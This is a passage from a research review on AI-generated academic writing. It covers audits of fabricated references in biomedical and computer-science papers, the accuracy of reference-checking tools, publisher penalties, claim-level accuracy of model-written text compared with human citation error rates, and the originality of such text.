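These results conflict less than they appear to. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are newer than the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Topaz and colleagues name. Walters and Wilder's prompts also let a model choose what to cite, while Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit one passage. An average over strong and weak models will also be much higher than the rate for the best ones. Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire overall while the effect stays strong in individual models. They also found that hallucination in niche subjects had weakened but not expired, which fits the higher rates that Linardon and colleagues found for less studied disorders.

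On this evidence, the best recent models now rarely invent references when they write a general literature review. The same may not be true of small models, or of requests for a source on one obscure point without web search. Nobody has shown how GPT-6.1-Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 would do on the passages that Topaz and colleagues used, so these newer models may rarely invent references on that harder task too.

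Turner considers any rate above zero too high. Even a low rate adds up over a long reference list. If each reference a model gives has an independent 1% chance of being invented, a paper that takes all 50 of its references from the model unchecked has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of containing at least one fake. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 5%.

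## How many invented references reach published papers?

In biomedical papers from the second half of 2025, between one in 370 and one in 7,700 references were to works that do not exist. These figures come from the two largest audits so far, both from 2026, and the true rate is probably closer to one in 370. Even that is far below the rates at which models invent references when prompted. But the rate in papers has risen steeply since 2023, and at some computer science conferences several percent of papers now cite at least one nonexistent work.

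### Counting titles that nobody can find

Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references are invented without deciding whether any particular one is. They looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of research papers, and matched 95.1%. Many of the rest were websites or news articles, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. They used a language model to remove the non-academic sources, then cleaned up the titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers cited the same title, so an invented reference could pass as real if several papers had cited it.

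Some of the unmatched references are real works that the databases lack. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as ordinary error and counted only the excess as invented. For example, if 0.5% of titles had been unmatched in 2022 and 0.8% in 2025, they would have estimated that 0.3% of references in 2025 were invented.

| Collection | References checked | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
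|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 19.2 million, from a 10% sample of papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The first three are preprint servers, while PubMed Central holds mostly peer-reviewed papers. The SSRN rate looks the least reliable, because 767 is 1.91% of only about 40,000 references. The estimate of 146,932 invented references for all of 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

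### Checking references that carry an identifier

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) judged references one at a time in *Fabricated citations*, their audit in *The Lancet*. They started with the 125.6 million references in 2,471,758 open-access papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, and kept the 97.1 million with a PMID, the number PubMed gives each paper it indexes.

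For each one, they retrieved the record for that number and compared it with what the citing paper had printed. Among the mismatches, software removed merely garbled references, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed those that looked like formatting differences, such as a shortened title. The researchers then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They recorded a reference error if they found the work and a fabricated reference if they did not.

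The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. When three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries, the system's precision was 91%, so about nine in every 100 references it labelled as fabricated were probably not fabricated. The researchers did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system catches.

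### Why the two rates differ about twentyfold

Topaz and colleagues report 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so the rate is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central a few months earlier was 0.27%, about 20 times as high. Their estimate for August 2025 alone is twice the number that Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

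The PMID probably explains most of the gap. A work that does not exist has no PMID, so an invented reference can enter the *Lancet* audit only if it carries another paper's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that publishers' or PubMed Central's matching software usually assigns these numbers, since few journals ask authors for PMIDs. If so, the audit caught fakes that the software had matched to the wrong paper but would have excluded those it correctly left unmatched, along with the websites and books.

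Both results could then be roughly right. The papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 51 references each, of which 11 or 12 had no PMID. At a rate of 0.27%, 10,000 such papers would contain about 1,370 invented references. Topaz and colleagues found 51, so the other 1,320 or so would have to be among the 115,000 references without a PMID. That would make 1.1% of the references in this group invented, which is plausible because invented references are most likely to lack a PMID.

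Zhao and colleagues' figure could still be too high. Their method counts any rise in unmatched titles since 2022 as hallucination, even if some of it came from authors citing more sources that databases cover poorly. If those citations had added just 0.1 percentage points, they would account for more than a third of the PubMed Central estimate. Both audits could also undercount, because they miss references that give a real title with invented authors. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a better guide to the total, but it isn't precise to two decimal places.

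An audit that counts every unmatched reference as a fake can greatly overstate how many were invented. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 citations in 50 surveys of AI research and could not trace 939 of them, or 17%. By İlter's own classification, 737 of the 939 were real papers whose details had been garbled when software read the PDF, and another 154 had DOIs that did not work, some of them because the software had cut them short. Only 48, or 0.9% of all the citations, looked purely invented. The 17% rate showed no clear trend over 16 months, as one would expect if it mostly reflected software errors. İlter nevertheless presents the rate as a sign of decay caused by AI-assisted writing.

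### Conference papers

Audits of conferences cover far fewer papers, but people can check suspicious references by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology, in 2024 and 2025. It covered only references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, whose papers are well indexed. Software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. In each of those papers, the researchers searched for the flagged works until they found one fake or had cleared them all.

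The researchers confirmed invented references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers checked only some references and trusted the papers' authors in doubtful cases.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, also counted references with real titles but substantially wrong author lists. In 2025, about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. Some award-winning papers had them too. Such references usually made up less than 1% of all references.

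The problem is smaller in computing education. *Testing Our Foundations* examined references in 5,225 papers published since 2021 and confirmed 30 hallucinated ones in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, hallucinated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one. These numbers are small, and a single paper at another venue contained seven of the 30. Thirteen of the references were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors, so an audit that checks only whether titles exist would have overlooked them.

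### Which papers and authors are affected

Most affected papers have only a few fabricated references. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers (91%) had one or two. In one of the extreme cases, a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the auditors checked were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on arXiv. The share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points.

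Less experienced authors are more likely to cite invented works. Zhao and colleagues counted the papers that each last author had published up to 2022 and compared authors in the same field and period. Those who cited invented works had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Solo authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list. Rates were highest in social science and computer science.

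Review articles are a particular concern because readers rely on them to summarise the evidence. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from the University of Minnesota, gives the *Lancet* audit's rates as 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 for other papers. Some of the fabricated references have already been copied into other articles, including systematic reviews that inform clinical care, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works.

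The invented references also give credit to the wrong people. Zhao and colleagues found that the real scientists named in them had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names.

### What moderators and peer reviewers miss

ArXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, which the researchers estimate is 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators therefore remove some invented references by rejecting weak papers for other reasons. But they accept most submissions, so an estimated 78.8% of invented references still get through.

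Journals do not catch many of the rest. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. This figure covers only preprints that journals published, so it doesn't show how many papers editors rejected because of their references.

There is some evidence that reviewers filter out papers with invented references. Authors who submit to the ACL conferences can choose to make their manuscripts public during review. In the three 2025 rounds that Sakai and colleagues examined, software flagged at least one reference in 24% to 30% of these public manuscripts, compared with 18% of the papers accepted that year. However, most flags are false alarms, and authors made only about a fifth of manuscripts public.

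A journal's prestige is only a limited safeguard against invented references. Zhao and colleagues ranked biomedical journals by impact and found the lowest rates in the top tenth and the highest in the bottom tenth. In the groups between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

### Are language models the cause?

Neither large audit can show that a language model wrote a particular reference. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues could not determine what caused the fabricated citations. The possible causes it lists are careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts.

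The timing of the increase points to language models. Unmatched references increased in 2023 after years of stability, but the steepest growth began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. Publication time cannot fully explain the delay, because preprints don't have to wait for journals and their rates also rose most steeply from 2024.

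Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that AI search tools and research assistants had begun to supply citations automatically. But tools that retrieve real papers should invent fewer references. In 2026, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found that none were invented. Alternatively, researchers may have first used chatbots to polish their prose and only later to find sources.

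The wording of papers provides a second kind of evidence. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much AI-style language appears in arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more of it had more invented references, and so did individual papers. The correlation across subfields was 0.44, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between them, and fields that use AI heavily may also have more inexperienced authors or more hurried papers. Still, the timing and the wording together are hard to explain without language models.

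Paper mills probably contribute to the problem. Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references, on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. But paper mills existed long before 2023 and can use language models, so they may be one way AI-generated references get into print.

Ordinary error is a weaker explanation for the increase. About one in four references in medical journals contains an error, according to the *Lancet* audit as quoted by CIDRAP. However, a wrong year or page number does not create a title that exists nowhere, and there is no obvious reason for such mistakes to have become more common since 2023.

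Authors can also copy a fake without using AI. Sakai and colleagues found that several real papers cite a 2024 conference paper that does not exist but has a Google Scholar entry. In a survey of 97 researchers for *GhostCite*, which Tay summarises, 41.5% said they copied formatted references without checking them. Copying only spreads fakes that already exist, so language models are the most likely source of most of the increase, though nobody has measured their share.

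The newest models invent references much less often, which may eventually lower the rate. It is too early to tell, because Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and Topaz and colleagues' in February 2026, when the rate was still rising.

### How accurate are the checking tools?

Current tools work as a first screen but raise too many false alarms to be trusted alone. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on references from three documents, and the table gives the results for each.

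| Tool | Problematic references caught, out of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, because nearly a third of the test references were problematic, while in published papers the share is usually below 1%. If an editor ran RefChecker on 10,000 references, 40 of them invented, then at the rates in the table it would catch about 39 and wrongly flag about 5,050 sound ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Three documents are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, and the tools' results depend heavily on how well they read each file. Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, had it search the web again for references it could not resolve, and scanned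 one conference for about $0.04 a paper.

General-purpose models have the same weakness. In an article about the citation-checking tool CiteAudit, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 caught many fakes but also flagged nearly half of all legitimate citations.

A paper is more likely to contain a fake reference when several of its references are flagged. Sakai and colleagues confirmed at least one fake in 5% of papers with one flagged reference (123 of 2,256), 61% of those with four (17 of 28), and all of those with nine or more. Extraction errors tend to affect only an occasional reference, so they are less likely to explain several flags in one paper.

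The records that tools use to check references can also be wrong. For *Testing Our Foundations*, coders examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's database. In 229 cases, the error was in the database rather than the printed paper.

### Penalties and checks in 2026

In May 2026, arXiv said it would suspend authors for a year if a submission contained clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or a leftover instruction to fill in real data. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and complaints from readers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, but would leave a collaboration of thousands to identify and discipline the person who submitted the paper. After the suspension, some authors can submit a paper only once a reputable journal or conference has accepted it, a condition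 that typically applies to three papers. Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

Several conferences now reject a paper without a full review if it contains invented references. ICLR, a machine learning conference, treats such references as a breach of its code of ethics. In final checks for its 2026 conference, ACL found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, is screening every submission to EMNLP. It says that senior committee members will verify each flag, and that one unverifiable reference could lead to rejection and bar all the authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027.

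Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties. They argue that a fake reference may come from a contaminated database, that a few bad references usually call only for a correction, and that conferences should give authors a checking tool before they submit. They found no confirmed fake in about 19 of every 20 papers with a single flag, which is why EMNLP's human check matters.

Journals have moved more slowly. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors, and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the citations are suspect. PLOS was still exploring ways to screen all its submissions.

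Editors and researchers also disagree about what to do with papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want any paper with a hallucinated reference retracted, because its authors took responsibility for the whole text. Topaz would retract a paper if the fake references are central to its conclusions, but thinks a correction is more proportionate when one or two are incidental. Under that approach, most of the 2,810 papers would probably need only a correction, but someone would first have to read each one to see what the fake references were meant to support.

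## How accurate are the claims in AI-generated academic text?

A paper can contain false statements even if all its references are real. Experts who checked scientific text that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 could confirm 85% to 88% of it. A late-2025 research agent that searched the literature and analysed data for hours at a time scored 79% on harder material. Models have also left out important results and stated findings more broadly than the original papers did. Human authors make some of the same mistakes. About one in six citations in medical writing misreports its source or contains another error.

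### How claim-level checking works

Many researchers check AI-generated text one claim at a time, because a single score for a whole article doesn't show where the errors are. They split the text into statements that can each be true or false, often using a language model. For example, the sentence "In a 2019 trial of 200 patients, the drug halved relapses and caused no serious side effects" makes at least four claims, about the year, the number of patients, the relapses and the side effects. The checker looks for evidence on each claim and labels it. If the trial had 240 patients and everything else is correct, the sentence scores three out of four.

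Measured accuracy depends on how much text is judged at once. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) judges whole sentences and gives a sentence zero if any part of it is wrong.

Accuracy scores also depend on the evidence used to check each statement. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tests research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a report. A language model pairs each statement with the page it cites and decides whether the page supports it. This measures whether the citation supports the statement, not whether the statement is true, and it misses statements without a citation. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instead has an agent search for its own evidence and label each statement right, wrong or unknown. Its score is the share of all statements labelled right, so a statement that can't be verified lowers the score as much as a false one. Writers often cite a source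 once and then make several more claims from it, so *DEER* (2025) traces an uncited claim back to the earlier sentence that carries the citation.

### Expert checks of GPT-4's articles

Safrai and Orwig (2024), in *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing*, had GPT-4 write a short review of fertility preservation for men and prepubertal boys, a subject in which both specialize. They identified 27 statements that would normally need a citation, searched PubMed and Google Scholar for evidence, and judged four of the statements wrong, for an accuracy of 85%.

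Two of the four errors are clear. GPT-4 wrote that the second cell division in sperm production yields "four haploid secondary spermatocytes", when it yields spermatids, and it listed electroejaculation as an option for two conditions that the procedure does not treat. The other two are closer to loose wording. For example, GPT-4 wrote that analysing a semen sample determines "the viability of freezing", when the analysis measures the sample's quality. A more lenient reader might have accepted both and put the accuracy at 93%. With only 27 statements, the underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 32%.

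Safrai and Orwig rated the article 5 out of 5 for relevance, but 2 to 3 for depth and 3 for how up to date it was. Its lack of depth probably made it more accurate, because vague text contains few claims that can be wrong.

*Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* reports a larger check of more specialised claims, in which four scientists reviewed 403 sentences that GPT-4 wrote about what 20 groups of genes do. They found evidence for every fact stated in 354 of the sentences (88%). Of the other 49, 15 (about 4% of the total) gave a gene the wrong function and 34 (about 8%) were speculation that the scientists could not confirm.

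Kacena, Plotkin and Fehrenbacher (2024), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Scientific Review Articles*, describe a larger experiment that included the COVID-19 drafts by Awosanya and colleagues. Teams set out to write nine articles on three topics in bone and muscle research, covering each topic without AI, with GPT-4 alone, and with GPT-4 working from sources that people had chosen. They completed eight. In the drafts by GPT-4 alone, up to 70% of the references were faulty. This is not a rate of false sentences, so it can't be compared with Safrai and Orwig's 15%.

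The time spent on corrections partly indicates the quality of the prose. GPT-4 generally saved time, but on COVID-19 Awosanya and colleagues spent 219 hours on the AI-assisted article and 115 on the human one. Experience may partly explain the difference, since a medical student led the AI-assisted article and a senior postdoctoral researcher led the human one. *Using AI to Write a Review Article* reports that GPT-4's unaided draft on fracture healing was the least accurate, although the team edited the human draft the most.

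Checking each claim for accuracy would miss some of the faults that Awosanya and colleagues describe. GPT-4 often gave a study's conclusion without its design or specific results. In one case, the researchers told it to cite a paper that the human authors had used to show how the NLRP3 inflammasome, a group of proteins involved in inflammation, may contribute to bone loss. GPT-4 described osteoporosis and its treatments but never mentioned the inflammasome, so the passage missed the reason for citing the paper, even if every sentence was true.

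### What ChatGPT left out of trial abstracts

Omissions are easier to measure with a checklist. In *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?*, Hwang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the full text of 62 randomised trials from leading journals. They asked for an abstract of each that followed the journal's rules and CONSORT-A, a standard list of what a trial abstract should report. Assessors then scored these abstracts and the originals on 18 items without knowing who or what had written them.

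| | Original authors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 18 | 11.89 | 7.89 | 5.18 |
| Stated a conclusion | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Gave the main result for each group | 95% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported harms | 66% | 15% | 13% |
| Hallucinated items per abstract | Not reported | 0.03 | 1.13 |

GPT-3.5 lost marks almost entirely because it left items out. Its rate of 0.03 hallucinated items per abstract amounts to about two across all 62 abstracts. GPT-4 produced about 70, but four of its abstracts described an unrelated study, so all 18 items in each were false. Those four abstracts can account for nearly all of GPT-4's hallucinated items. GPT-4 appears to have failed to process the supplied text in these cases, and excluding them would raise its mean score only to about 5.5.

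The assessors also chose the most readable abstract for each trial, picking GPT-3.5's in 62% of cases and the original in 31%. A reader would therefore have had little reason to suspect that GPT-3.5 had usually left out the main results.

### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can also keep a finding but remove its limits. In one trial, youths with type 2 diabetes who took either of two weekly doses of dulaglutide had better blood sugar control over 26 weeks than those who took a placebo. A summary by Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

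Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, based on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. The table shows the share of texts with such a conclusion when the models summarised 100 medical abstracts. The second column of figures is for a prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies.

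| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

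Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model that got both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Temperature controls how random a model's wording is, and setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

The study also compared the models with specialists, who had already summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as nearly five times as likely as the specialists' to contain a generalised conclusion, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in percentages. In the table, for example, going from 20% to 89% multiplies the share by about 4.5 but the odds by about 32.

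These percentages are not rates of false statements, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether any generalisation was justified. For example, one original abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a type of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Many scientists would accept that change of tense, and over half of the 200 original abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models generally did worse, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo, and all ten models date from March 2025 or earlier.

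### Research agents that search the web

Models that search can cite real pages, but the pages may not support what they write. SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, tested whether the sources chatbots cited for medical answers supported each statement. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that the study found working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models with retrieval. The paper adds that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the reader's purpose, for instance because it is out of date or covers a different population.

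In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check reports written by the AI agent of the same name. The agent, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question, works for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers and writes reports that cite a paper or a piece of code for every statement. The scientists judged 102 statements from three reports without seeing the cited sources, either by looking for support in the literature or by running their own analysis.

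Of the 102 statements, 81 (79.4%) were rated accurate. The published percentages imply that 47 of 55 statements from data analysis were right (85.5%), as were 23 of 28 from the literature (82.1%), but only 11 of 19 that combined the two into an interpretation (57.9%). With only 19 interpretations, that last rate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 36% to 77%. It makes sense that interpretations were the least accurate, because an interpretation can be wrong even if the data and literature behind it are right, and no search result will contain the answer.

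The developers ran this check themselves on reports they considered representative, and the only labels were "supported" and "refuted". The check is also more than a year old, so newer agents may well do better.

### How reliable are the checkers?

Experts miss many errors in AI-generated reports. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports that research agents had written on questions in the specialists' fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of those contained an error that the researchers had planted. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, while rejecting every one would have scored 80%. They must have caught between about half and three-quarters of the planted errors, depending on how they did on the true claims.

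The planted errors imitated real ones, such as a citation to the wrong paper, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualifier. Some claims can take hours to verify, and each report had 40, so fatigue probably contributed to the missed errors. Safrai and Orwig had fewer and simpler statements to check, but they may also have missed some errors. If so, GPT-4's article was less than 85% accurate.

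The specialists were much more accurate as auditors. Software checked the claims, and when its result differed from the current label, a specialist reviewed the software's evidence and decided which was better supported. After four rounds with increasingly capable software, the specialists' accuracy on the tests reached 90.9%. Some of that gain came from evidence that the software found and the specialists had not.

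Language models are cheaper than human checkers, but they can be too lenient or too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers compared 80 claims from research agents' reports with the cited excerpts. In 85% of the cases where the model and a researcher disagreed, the model rated the claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test on news reporting, the model rejected many claims that experts had accepted. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these claims and found that 60% were correctly rejected or ambiguous. One claim, for example, was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

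Ambiguity accounts for much of the disagreement. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, researchers were often confused by claims from one tool, Elicit. Without those claims, they agreed with the model 75% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. The choice of evidence also matters. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared two automatic checkers with human judgements on a sample of 958 scientific claims. The better checker agreed with people 69% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.27. Even that may overstate its reliability, because the people had mainly seen the same search results as the checker.

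Few studies show how much their results depend on disagreements between annotators. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines numbers in papers by AI research agents, does so by reporting its results twice, once against the first annotator's labels and once using only the claims both annotators agreed on.

### How often do human authors misreport their sources?

AI error rates are hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. The best human figure concerns citation support. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 citations in medical texts against their sources. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% had major errors, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all. The citations date from 1984 to 2022, so chatbots can have contributed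 almost nothing to these errors, and the error rate did not improve over that period.

Some minor errors are very small, as when one author cited a study of "42 patients" that had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also count it as an error to cite a review for a result that first appeared elsewhere. Error rates vary widely, and Baethge and Jergas expect a new study to find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

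Jergas and Baethge had earlier put the total error rate at 25.4%, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015). Their later figure is lower mostly because they changed how they counted errors. If a paper cites one source twice and gets it wrong once, the error rate is 100% per source but 50% per citation. When they recounted the older studies per citation, they got 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, also found a lower rate when counting per citation.

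In the GPT-4 draft on COVID-19 for which people supplied the papers, 20.2% of references were faulty, which is close to the human rates. In the other draft, 63 references were real and correctly described, but 30 of these (48%) did not support the sentence that cited them, which is far worse than the human average. Both comparisons are rough because they set single unedited drafts against texts that were mostly published after peer review.

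There is no comparable human figure for the accuracy of statements in general. Neither Safrai and Orwig nor Mitchener and colleagues had their experts check a human-written text on the same subject under the same rules, so it isn't clear how much of the 15% or the 21% is due to the AI and how much to strict checkers or a difficult subject.

### What 99% accuracy means for a whole paper

Most papers can contain an error even when each claim is very likely to be right. If a paper makes 200 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% per claim, it is about 82%. At Kosmos's accuracy of 79.4%, a passage of ten statements would have about a 10% chance of being free of error.

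By the same calculation, if 8% of citations in human-written papers have major errors, a paper with 50 citations has less than a 2% chance of having no major citation errors.

However, errors are rarely independent. If a model summarizes one study incorrectly, every claim based on that summary may be wrong. Suppose the 200 claims come from 20 sources, ten claims each, and the ten claims from each source are either all right or all wrong. With the same 99% accuracy, the chance of an error-free paper rises from 13% to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The average is still two wrong claims per paper, but the errors now occur in groups of ten, in about one paper in five.

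Accuracy also differs between papers. If half of all papers are on familiar topics, where 99.9% of claims are accurate, and half are on obscure ones, where 98.1% are, the average is still 99%. About 82% of the papers on familiar topics would contain no errors, compared with only about 2% of those on obscure topics. The average would therefore badly mislead an author working on an obscure topic.

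## Is AI-generated writing original?

AI-generated writing usually shares little wording with existing text, but its ideas can be less new than they look. In a 2025 study, experts found that about a quarter of the AI-written research documents they reviewed restated published methods or borrowed heavily from them without credit. People who use chatbots for ideas also tend to produce more similar work. However, models can produce something new, since they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

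### Plagiarism scores in 2023

Early researchers mostly tested originality with plagiarism software. Khalil and Er (2023), in *Will ChatGPT get you caught?*, asked ChatGPT for 500-word essays on 50 topics and checked half of them with Turnitin and half with iThenticate. On average, Turnitin matched 13.7% of an essay to existing text and iThenticate matched 8.8%, and 40 of the 50 essays scored below 20%. The highest score was 64%, for an essay on the laws of physics that listed Newton's laws and the conservation laws, which textbooks state in much the same words.

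Khalil and Er concluded that ChatGPT can write on many topics "with high originality". Their scores support only the narrower conclusion that most of the essays would have passed a plagiarism check, which a paraphrase of an encyclopaedia article might also pass.

They also asked ChatGPT whether a chatbot had written each of the 50 essays, and it said yes for 46. But they didn't report giving it any essays by people. Always answering "yes" would have been right for all 50, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT can tell a chatbot's essays from a person's.

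In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the titles of 50 papers from five leading medical journals and asked it to write an abstract for each. On iThenticate's similarity scale from 0 to 100, ChatGPT's abstracts had a median score of 27. The real abstracts had a median of 100 because they were already published and the software matched them to the published text. ChatGPT's wording was fairly original, but its abstracts had no scientific value because it had made up all the data.

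It is also unclear what score should count as plagiarism. *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, a study of spine surgery abstracts, set the limit at 15%, citing "popular consensus". At least three-quarters of ChatGPT's abstracts in the study by Gao and colleagues would count as plagiarised under that limit, but ChatGPT could not have copied the real abstracts, because the journals published them in late 2022 and its training text ended in September 2021. The matches probably came from the titles in the prompts and from phrases common in medical abstracts. A free plagiarism website gave the same ChatGPT abstracts a median score of 0%, so the score also depends heavily on the software.

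### Why unusual wording is not a new idea

Researchers often measure the novelty of a language model's output by counting the short word sequences that are missing from the training text. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) points out that such measures may count a paraphrase as new.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared a measure of unusual wording with human judgement. Twenty-six professional writers rated expressions in short passages of fiction, some written by people and some by models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense, suited its context and seemed original. Among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual wording, the writers judged about 91% not creative.

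The 91% is less striking given that the writers rated only about 7% of all the expressions as original. Expressions with unusual wording were more likely to be creative, but the wording did not reliably show whether a particular expression was creative. About a quarter of the creative expressions had less unusual wording than average, including a human author's "Even when you're here, you're not here". GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" had very unusual wording but was among the examples that did not suit their context.

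Academic writing probably has the same problem, since an author can report a new finding in stock phrases or reword an old one. A low plagiarism score is therefore very weak evidence that a paper contains a new idea.

### How much training text do models reproduce?

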